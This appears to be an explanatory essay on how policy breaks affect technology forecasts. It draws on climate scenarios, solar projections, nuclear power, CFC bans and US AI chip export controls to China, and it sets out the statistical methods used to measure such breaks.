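*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares cumulative fossil CO₂ emissions up to 2100 in old and new scenarios: 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5, 3,438 in the new "high" scenario, and 2,528 in the new "medium" scenario. These are revisions to projections, and nobody can yet check them against emissions in 2100. The fall from 7,380 to 2,528 also partly reflects different policy assumptions, since SSP5-8.5 had no climate policy and the medium scenario continues the policy effort of 2025. In another new scenario, "medium to low", political constraints delay stronger action.

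### A policy that arrives in 2030

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change and climate policy. Its Delayed Transition scenario deliberately includes a policy break. Until 2030, governments follow only the policies they had already implemented, and then they impose strong measures to keep warming below 2 °C.

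Ju and colleagues describe how three large models of energy, land use and the economy produce this path. Two of the models normally calculate the whole path at once and assume perfect knowledge of the future, so their investors would start preparing for the 2030 policy years ahead. To prevent this, the modellers calculate the periods before and after the break separately. In the third model, decisions take account of only the near future.

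The model represents a country's taxes, subsidies and standards together as a shadow carbon price, which is the cost of the last tonne of emissions the country has to cut to meet its target. The modellers set the target and its date, and the model calculates the price needed to meet them.

Delayed Transition rests on the same policies as the Current Policies scenario until 2030, so its carbon price is low before the break. NGFS (2025) reports that the price in Current Policies reaches at most $10 a tonne by 2030. In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, where strong action begins in 2025, the price is at least $150 in 2030 and at least $450 in 2050. After 2030, the price in Delayed Transition has to jump to whatever the 2 °C limit requires. A separate economic model adds a temporary shock to business confidence by raising the premium that investors demand by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032.

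In the previous edition, annual emissions do not fall until 2030, according to a tutorial by Global Credit Data (2024). The later fall must therefore be steep. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year and can emit 800 billion more before it breaches a temperature limit. If emissions stay level for d years and then fall in a straight line to zero over T years, they total 40·d + 20·T billion tonnes. Setting that total equal to 800 gives T = 40 − 2·d, so each year of delay shortens the time available for the fall by two years.

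| Delay before cuts begin | Time left to reach zero | Cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 1.0 billion tonnes |
| 5 years | 30 years | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| 10 years | 20 years | 2.0 billion tonnes |
| 15 years | 10 years | 4.0 billion tonnes |

Each year of delay leaves two fewer years for emissions to fall. The network's own results, summarised in slides by NGFS (2025), also show that the required adjustment grows disproportionately with delay. Removing CO₂ from the air would give emissions more time to fall, but the Delayed Transition scenario allows only limited removal.

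The network holds some assumptions constant across its scenarios but not others. Each model uses the same investment costs for power plants in every scenario, so these costs do not change with the policy assumptions, whereas barriers do in the IEA's scenarios. But the modellers vary how governments use carbon tax revenue. In the orderly scenarios, governments put half into public investment and use the rest to pay down debt, while in the others they cut taxes. Comparing economic output under early and late action therefore partly measures a difference in fiscal policy.

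Scenarios can also differ in how much governments do. In Fragmented World, a related scenario whose trend also breaks in 2030, countries with net-zero targets achieve only 80% of them, and other countries continue with existing policies. The transition costs less than 1% of world output in 2050, compared with up to 1.6% in Net Zero 2050. But governments in Fragmented World do less and the world suffers more climate damage, so the lower transition cost does not show that waiting is cheaper.

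The models also leave out policy backsliding. No government repeals the strong measures once they begin, so the scenarios give a detailed example of a late start but don't show what happens when a pause ends.

### Forecasting the policy itself

Delayed Transition gives a date for the policy but no probability that governments will act on that date. The Inevitable Policy Response, a project commissioned by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, forecasts what governments will do. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* describes the project's main assumption as a ratchet, in which policy becomes more ambitious as climate damage grows. The project initially forecast a forceful and abrupt response by 2025.

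Events since then fit the ratchet poorly. The US federal government cut support for electric cars. Several other governments have strengthened their support for renewables since the Hormuz crisis, particularly in India, South-East Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) quotes the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, as saying that energy security now drives this expansion more than environmental concern. A few countries cannot settle a global forecast, but they show why the assumed cause of a policy matters, since a forecaster watching for climate damage would have missed what prompted the measures of 2026.

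Forecasters who agree about the direction of policy can still model its effects differently. In the Inevitable Policy Response, falling demand lowers the price of oil. Carbon Tracker was surprised that oil prices rose in every NGFS scenario it examined, including those with steep falls in demand. Prices may have risen partly because some of the figures NGFS publishes include the carbon tax. NGFS reports that pre-tax fossil fuel prices in Net Zero 2050 fall relative to current policies.

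### Solar power: projections and outcomes

The best-known failure of these scenarios concerns solar power. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the outlooks published since 1993, which showed that even their most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of renewables, especially solar panels.

The usual chart of this failure shows annual installations climbing steeply, with a series of nearly flat IEA projections branching off below. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *Predicting Solar*, found the same pattern in the 2026 edition. The world added 634 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, and the agency's central scenario projects additions of about 600 GW a year until 2040. Total capacity still grows when annual installations are flat. But if installations keep growing by 22% a year, a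 flat projection of them is 18% too low after one year, 63% too low after five and 86% too low after ten.

The agency usually replies that none of the outlook's scenarios is a forecast, because they show the consequences of particular policies and governments may adopt others. That is a sound defense when policies change, since a scenario of current policies has not failed if governments later introduce a new subsidy. But the scenario still includes a claim about how much solar power those policies would produce, and therefore about costs, factories and electricity grids. If the policies stay roughly as described and installations double anyway, that claim was wrong.

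The IEA also publishes actual forecasts. In its *Renewables 2026* report, the agency expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to Solarserver. That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly the flat line in the outlook. So readers who treat the scenario as a forecast for the next few years will be roughly right about what the agency expects. Cremieux adds that the agency's past forecasts were not much better than its scenarios.

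Cremieux also tested a simple alternative that combines the year's installations to date with a trend rule, using only the data available at each past date. The alternative's average error was about 21%, half that of the IEA's estimates. Its prediction ranges contained the outcome 95% of the time until 2023, and 82% of the time after that year's surge in building. Cremieux wrote the blog post under a one-hour limit, so the exact figures are less reliable than the long record of underestimates.

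The trend does not always hold, however. China connected 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers rushed to beat a change in electricity pricing. Cremieux therefore expects the world to add about 515 GW in 2026. The table compares three projections with that estimate.

| Projection for 2026 | Installations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trend rule without data from 2026 | 772 GW | 50% too high |
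| Flat line in the IEA outlook | about 600 GW | 17% too high |
| The IEA's separate forecast | 547 GW | 6% too high |

The flat projection was more accurate than the trend in a year when a policy change interrupted growth. This doesn't show that its method was sound, because a flat projection will look accurate whenever growth stops, whatever the reason.

### Separating policy errors from technology errors

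To find out how much of an error came from policy, an analyst can run the old model again with the policies that governments actually adopted. Write M(a) for the original projection under assumed policy a, M(b) for the new one under actual policy b, and Y for the outcome. Then

Y / M(a) = [M(b) / M(a)] × [Y / M(b)]

The first factor is the error about policy, and the second covers everything else, including costs, technology and demand. If the original projection was 100, the new run gave 150 and the outcome was 300, policy accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the rest for a factor of 2.

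The two factors overlap because policy and cost affect each other. Subsidies increase production, which helps manufacturers lower their costs, and cheaper panels then make governments more willing to support solar power. The second factor may therefore include the effects of past policy, and the first may include new policies that falling costs made possible. This still matters for forecasts. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) says that wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep up their recent growth.

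Without such a rerun, the IEA's most progressive scenarios provide the best evidence that weak policy assumptions don't fully explain the underestimates. These scenarios assumed more climate action than the agency's others and still projected too little solar power. If weak policy assumptions were the only cause, at least some of them should have projected too much. But a scenario can meet a climate target mainly through other technologies, so its overall ambition is a poor guide to how much support it assumes for solar power.

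Forecasters have also erred by assuming more policy than governments carried out. NCEA's *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from a think tank critical of the IEA, argues that scenarios based on promises diverged from what happened. Bousso, who criticises the agency from the other side, agrees that its earlier scenarios were probably too optimistic about governments carrying out climate policies. A forecaster can easily overestimate what governments will do while underestimating what solar manufacturers will do. These errors partly cancel in a projection of total emissions, so the total can look accurate even when both estimates are wrong.

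Not every clean technology has beaten expectations. In the 2024 edition of the IEA's net-zero scenario, warming peaked just below 1.6 °C. The IEA raised the scenario's near-term emissions in 2025, citing slow progress in efficiency, hydrogen, carbon capture and the electrification of some uses, and by 2026 the peak had risen to about 1.7 °C. A net-zero path is a target, so falling behind it is not a forecast error. But the slow progress is a reason not to conclude from solar's record that all new technologies grow faster than forecasters expect.

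The Chinese pricing change explains most of the error in the 2026 trend forecast, and developers made the drop look larger by rushing to build before the change. If 50 GW of the 2025 total would otherwise have been built in 2026, the totals without the rush would have been 584 GW in 2025 and 565 GW in 2026, a fall of 3% instead of the recorded 19%. Comparing only the recorded totals would greatly overstate the policy's lasting effect.

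### What carries over to other technologies

Forecasters of AI compute could specify policy almost exactly as the energy agencies do. They would give a cut-off date for the laws they include and say what happens when a law expires. If a rule capped the size of training runs until 2028, one scenario could keep the cap at the same level afterwards and another could tighten it. To isolate the cap's effect, they would use the same assumptions about demand and research methods in both scenarios, except where the cap changes them. They would also publish a forecast of what they expect to happen, separate from the scenarios.

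The NGFS assumes that nobody anticipates the policy. That is harder to justify for compute, because AI developers may buy chips before the policy takes effect, much as solar developers in China rushed to build. Modellers could run the scenario with and without early buying.

Ceilings fitted to early data on solar power have also proved too low. Cremieux estimated solar's maximum share of electricity by fitting an S-shaped curve across countries. The estimate was 6% in 2015, 9% in 2020 and 22% in 2026, and each time the leading country had already passed it. Adding such a ceiling would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse. A ceiling on compute should therefore come from the terms of a rule or a known physical limit, such as the supply of electricity.

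The size and direction of the solar errors do not carry over to compute forecasts. Most solar policies were meant to speed up growth, while a limit on compute would restrain it, so restrictions on nuclear power may be a closer precedent. A government could also restrict the largest AI training runs more easily than solar growth, because they take place in a few very large data centres, while solar growth comes partly from households and small businesses that buy rooftop panels.

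Compute also has no natural equivalent of the carbon budget. CO₂ accumulates in the atmosphere, so the late start in Delayed Transition forces a steeper path. If a cap on the compute used each year is adopted late, earlier use doesn't have to be offset by deeper cuts, but more chips will be in use and models will be more capable by the time the cap begins.

Lists of planned projects might give earlier warning of a trend break than annual totals, but only if the projects usually go ahead. Cremieux found that lists of planned US power plants predicted the following year's construction better than the previous year's total did. British planning permissions were a much worse guide, implying 17 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, when developers built less than 1 GW. A forecaster who counts announced data centres would need to know whether they usually get built.

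## What past policies did to technology trends

Several technologies have grown more slowly, or disappeared, after governments restricted them. Forecasters can use these cases to estimate how much a policy might change a trend, and how quickly. To measure a restriction's effect, analysts need a baseline for how the technology would have grown without it. They can estimate this from the technology's own past or from something similar that the policy did not restrict.

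### How analysts measure a break

Intervention analysis, another name for the interrupted time series method introduced earlier, relies on the technology's own past and adds a term that switches on at the date of the policy. For a growing technology it is convenient to model the yearly change in the logarithm, ΔL(t) = L(t) − L(t − 1), which is the growth rate. The basic equation is then

ΔL(t) = g + ω·X(t) + ε(t)

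where g is the trend growth rate, X(t) is 1 while the policy acts and 0 otherwise, ω is the change in growth that the policy causes, and ε(t) is random variation. If compute grows fourfold a year, a complete stop means that ω = −log 4. Catch-up growth needs another term, with a positive coefficient, that switches on when the policy ends.

A policy's effect can be a lasting step in level, a change of slope, or a pulse, which is a brief shift in level. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, advise analysts to choose the shape and a plausible range of delays before looking at the results. One event can produce different shapes in different data. Bad publicity about statins in Australia caused a pulse in the number of patients who stopped taking the drugs, but a lasting step down in the number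 of prescriptions filled. Similarly, a pulse in quarterly chip sales leaves a step in the stock of chips. People may also react early. When Australia announced tighter rules for the sedative alprazolam, doctors began prescribing less of it before the rules took effect.

For an effect that builds up gradually, the model can use a "transfer function". After k periods the effect on the level is

ω₀·(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

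where ω₀ is the effect in the first period and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If ω₀ is −10 and δ is 0.5, the effect is −10, then −15, then −17.5, and it approaches −20. An analyst who measures only the first period finds half the eventual effect.

Growth may also change on a date other than the policy's legal date. To look for an unknown date, the analyst splits the series at each possible point, measures how much better two separate models fit than one, and keeps the point with the largest improvement. This estimates when the break happened but does not identify its cause. Testing many dates makes a large improvement more likely to occur by chance, so the improvement has to be larger to count as evidence. For a change in one coefficient, the usual 5% threshold for the test statistic is about 3.8 if the analyst names the date in advance, and nearly 9 after a search through the middle 70%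 of the series.

The other approach is to compare the restricted technology with an unrestricted one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a US rule of 2007 on exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, and officials removed 18 of them before it took effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. In simplified form, they estimated

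y(f,t) = β·T(f)·P(t) + a(f) + b(t) + ε(f,t)

where y is an outcome for firm f in year t, such as research spending. T is 1 for firms that had imported restricted products, and P is 1 from 2007 onwards. The term a(f) allows for lasting differences between firms, and b(t) for changes that affect all of them. The coefficient β, known as the difference-in-differences estimate, is the extra change in the exposed firms after 2007.

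Exposed firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell in value by about 90% of their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other countries filled only part of the gap. Meanwhile, the firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents.

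This comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after one, but officials chose which 18 categories to remove partly by whether China could buy the product elsewhere, rather than at random. Patents also measure effort better than capability. Restrictions can reduce patenting too. Later US sanctions on individual Chinese firms lowered the number and quality of their patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors.

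When no single untreated case is similar enough to the treated one, analysts can combine several into a weighted average, called a synthetic control. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used one to compare countries where a petition website offered AI with countries where it did not. A synthetic control for China's AI industry would be hard to build because no combination of other countries' AI industries resembles it.

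### The Lucas critique

The rule changed how much research the exposed Chinese firms did, so a model of their behaviour before 2007 would have given wrong predictions for later years. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in general form in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that the pattern depended on people's expectations. If a government raised inflation deliberately, firms and workers would come to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly, and the gain in employment would disappear.

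Hendry and Pretis's simulation, in which the private sector's response cancelled a policy's effect, is an extreme case of the same problem. A response can also offset only part of the effect. Suppose a developer produces 100 units of useful work with 100 chips, and an analyst predicts that a cut to 50 chips would reduce output to 50 units. If the developer responds to the shortage by getting 40% more work out of each chip, output falls only to 70 units.

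The critique applies more strongly to some relations than to others. A law does not change how many operations a given chip can perform per second, but it may well change how hard engineers try to save operations, where companies put their data centres and how many chips they keep in reserve. Data from a similar earlier policy help because they include some of these responses.

### Nuclear power

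Nuclear power fell further short of its forecasts than almost any other large technology. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected as much as 4,450 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2000. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts, about a thirteenth of that. The US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had 104.

US reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, between two licensing pauses that might seem to explain the fall. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out full environmental reviews, and the commission stopped issuing licences for about a year and a half. Regulators paused licensing again after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and required changes to reactors already under construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they later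 cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. An analyst who studied completed reactors could easily misdate the break to the accident, because reactors come into service about ten years after they are ordered.

Weak demand for electricity explains a large part of the shortfall in nuclear reactors. US electricity generation had been growing by about 7% a year, which would have multiplied it sixfold between 1973 and 2000. After the 1973 oil crisis raised prices and slowed the economy, it roughly doubled. Demand in 2000 was about a third of what it would have been on the old trend, while the number of reactors was about a tenth of the forecast. If nuclear power had kept its expected share of that smaller market, the United States would have had over 300 reactors, about three times the actual number, so other causes account for the rest of the shortfall.

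France's experience supports this rough division. Its government strongly backed nuclear power and built standard designs in series. Planners envisaged about 170 reactors by 2000, but even with this support the country had fewer than 60, about a third of the plan.

The remaining American shortfall is harder to divide between regulation and cost, because regulation helped raise costs. New safety rules required more steel, concrete and labour. Changes during construction caused delays, and utilities paid high interest on their loans in the meantime. Poor management and one-off designs also raised costs, and coal was a cheap alternative. After inflation, plants finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those finished in the early 1970s. An estimate of regulation's effect will therefore miss much of it if cost is held constant, and exaggerate it if the whole increase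 is attributed to regulation.

Germany's nuclear phase-out was a clearer policy break. The country had 17 reactors at the start of 2011, closed eight that year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed the last three in April 2023. Forecasters could read the closing dates in the law, although governments changed those dates more than once.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Restricting one use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) delayed growth in their production for more than a decade but did not end it. CFCs were once common in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974, when chemists warned that they could damage the ozone layer, the world made about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. Many consumers gave up sprays, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Production fell to about 600,000 tonnes in 1982, but other uses kept growing, and by 1987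 it was back to about 800,000 tonnes.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered all uses of CFCs and first required industrial countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 instead required them to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that world consumption of all CFCs fell 97%, from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 35,000 tonnes in 2006.

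It also estimates that CFC consumption would have reached about 3 million tonnes in 2010 without the treaty. That baseline depends heavily on which years' trend is extended. Production of the main types was about the same in 1974 and 1987, so extending the trend between those years keeps total consumption at 1.1 million tonnes. Between 1982 and 1987 production grew by almost 6% a year, and extending that rate gives about 4.4 million tonnes. Because the treaty nearly eliminated CFC consumption, estimates of how much it prevented in 2010 differ by a factor of about four between these two baselines.

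Regulation helped create the substitutes that made the steep fall in CFCs possible. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for alternatives in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Many users needed no new chemical. Electronics firms, for example, could clean circuit boards with water-based products or avoid the need to clean them. Other users switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

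Not everyone complied with the phase-out of CFCs. Smugglers sold them in the United States in the mid-1990s. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect production that no government had reported by sampling the air, but there is no equivalent check for computer chips.

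### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. That aim includes no number, so nobody can score it as a forecast of Chinese compute.

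The first rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. The American chip designer Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower connections. BIS restricted those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. BIS required licences for the H20 in April 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of these chips China bought legally. The last column shows its totals divided by the length of each period.

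| Period | Nvidia chips sold legally | Number | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 31,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 149,000 |

Demand for AI chips took off worldwide at about the time the controls began in October 2022, and the first rule left a nearly equivalent product on sale. An intervention analysis with a step at that date would therefore wrongly attribute a fivefold increase in legal sales to the controls. The levelling off after October 2023 is better evidence of a restriction, because world sales kept climbing. However, H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, and the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

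Policy also changed direction. The United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the United States began to review applications to sell the more powerful H200 case by case, after previously presuming that it would refuse them. A single variable that is 0 before 2022 and 1 afterwards cannot represent these changes.

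Legal imports are also a small part of the total. ChinaTalk adds up four sources and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
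| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. This agreement lends the figure some support, but ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten.

The world total was about 20 million, so China had access to roughly 14% of it. Excluding remote access, China's share was 9%, close to the share of about 10% since 2022 that Epoch AI derives from customs records and Chinese production. Remote access matters here because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

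To estimate the controls' effect from these figures, an analyst needs to know what share China would have had without the controls. If that share would have been 15%, or 3 million H100-equivalents, the controls reduced Chinese compute by about 7%, but if it would have been 30%, they reduced it by more than half. Analysts cannot determine the share using data from before October 2022, because the market for AI chips was small then and Chinese demand had barely begun to grow.

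#### Smuggling and stockpiles

Forecasters anticipated smuggling. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the American policy institute IAPS, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow with Chinese demand. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely volume of each. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the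 total would be 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the diverted compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. It is therefore hard to tell whether a higher estimate means that smugglers have moved more chips or that prosecutors have found more of them.

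Stockpiling makes the policy look weaker at first than it will later be. Six months before the December 2024 rule, the press reported plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says this gave the Chinese company Huawei ample time to stockpile it. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts, some of them in violation of US rules. Some of the "Chinese" compute in the table therefore depends on foreign parts that China may be unable to replace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

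#### Trade with other countries

Difference-in-differences can measure the effect on trade more directly. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly exports of 32 product categories from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products and destinations subject to US controls with those that were not. The controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and the increase became clear after about eight months.

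The 21% does not measure lost compute, because the trade categories mix AI chips with many other kinds and a large share of Nvidia's products ship from Asian factories without passing through the United States. The rise in equipment sales may partly reflect buying ahead of the controls that Japan and the Netherlands introduced in 2023.

The results also show why the policy must not affect the comparison group. If a control cuts US exports from 100 to 79, and Japanese exports rise from 100 to 121 as buyers switch, subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 42, twice the actual US loss of 21. Bonnet and colleagues avoided this error by estimating the US and foreign effects separately.

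#### Foreign data centres

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Until November 2026, the controls mainly limited where chips could go, so a forecaster who treated them as a limit on Chinese compute would have modelled the wrong quantity.

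The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the capacity of about 750 H100s. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The first full effects should therefore come no earlier than February 2027.

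Losing all remote access would cut the compute available to China by 36%, based on ChinaTalk's central figures. The actual loss should be smaller if BIS grants licences, customers split their work among small unlinked data centres, or providers hide who their customers are. The remote share had also been rising. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress put it at a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

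#### Model releases and efficiency

Chinese models stayed close to American ones throughout. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, they have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7% difference between the top models. Both measures can be right, because a few percentage points may take months to gain. Both may understate the American lead if they leave out restricted models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026.

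According to Rhodium Group, BIS officials expected in early 2025 that Chinese developers would fall further behind as data centres elsewhere filled with Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Chinese developers had just shown how much they could do with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes, and offered R1 at about 4% of the price of the comparable OpenAI model. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cite a Tencent model that ran on H20s to argue that such efficiency gains had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

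DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls in general than it first appears. The H800 chips DeepSeek used were legal under the first rule and nearly as fast as the chips they replaced, so its success is better evidence that BIS set a loose limit than of what developers can do under a tight one. Efficiency also improves without controls, so only the extra improvement caused by scarcity counts as a response to policy. Rhodium Group expects developers elsewhere to adopt the same techniques and apply them to larger amounts of compute.

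A stable gap of about seven months has several possible explanations. The controls may have had little effect on models, or they may have held back Chinese developers who would otherwise have caught up. Or following may be easier than leading, since developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of American models. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the first controls, so it includes no earlier gap to compare with.

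#### Who thinks the controls worked

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for American and Chinese AI, calls the controls on Chinese developers' compute "incredibly successful". In its account, those developers stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes and illicit copying of American models, and tighter rules could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the controls.

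Nvidia, which loses sales when the rules tighten, disagreed. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States, and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reported that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted that claim. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, also opposes the current approach. Castro leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include corporations. ITIF (2025) argues that broad restrictions cut American firms off from world markets and create openings for Chinese competitors.

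Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say the shortage of compute is a main constraint, and Rhodium Group reports a similar admission from DeepSeek. These statements are somewhat credible because they contradict the Chinese government's claim that the controls are futile. But the executives also have an interest in saying this, because they want to buy more American chips.

Much of the disagreement over chip export controls on China comes from looking at different outcomes. Supporters point out that legal chip sales stopped growing and that buyers turned to smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and slower domestic chips. Critics respond that it is hard to find a break in the progress of Chinese models. The evidence supports both observations. The evidence that the controls reduced China's compute is much stronger than the evidence on how much they reduced it, and it is not yet clear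 how far they delayed Chinese models.

### Size, delay and substitution

The largest break was in CFCs, where governments restricted every major use and users had alternatives. Consumption fell by 97%, but this took almost twenty years. The chip controls restricted only one country's access, and the rest of the world kept buying chips in growing numbers, so there was still demand for evading the controls and a supply of chips to do it with. Forecasters of a compute limit's effects should therefore ask who may still buy chips before asking how strict the limit is.

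Substitutes arrive at different speeds. Nvidia was selling a compliant chip within months of the first controls, and foreign equipment makers increased their sales within a year, but China's domestic chip industry is still far behind after four years. The effect of a restriction may therefore be small at first, grow as governments close loopholes and stocks run out, and shrink again if domestic production succeeds. A model with a single step would capture only the average of these phases.

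All three technologies are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Historians write about policies that coincided with dramatic change, and seldom about those that left a trend unchanged. Suppose 16 of 20 restrictions reduce a technology's use by 5% and the other four reduce it by 60%. The average reduction is 16%, but someone who reads only about those four will expect 60%. To avoid this bias, an analyst can list the policies before looking at their outcomes, as Bonnet and colleagues did for four rounds of chip controls.

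A list of past policies should include rules that were never enforced. In January 2025 the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world from that May. Forecasters at the time had good reason to include it in their scenarios, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule that restricted remote access.

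## From compute growth to capability growth

The chip controls restricted compute, but most people want to know how a limit would change what AI can do. To forecast that, analysts need a baseline for compute and an estimate of how much capability grows with compute.

### Slower growth without any policy

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. A developer can sustain both rates only by giving training a larger share of its chips. If training starts with a tenth of the stock, its share rises to 23% after one year and 52% after two, which leaves little room for further increases. Edelman and Ho likewise expected training compute to keep growing at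 this pace for only another year or two.

They also expected growth in the stock to slow, because larger projects have a longer lead time (the period between planning a new AI model and deploying it).

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
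| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

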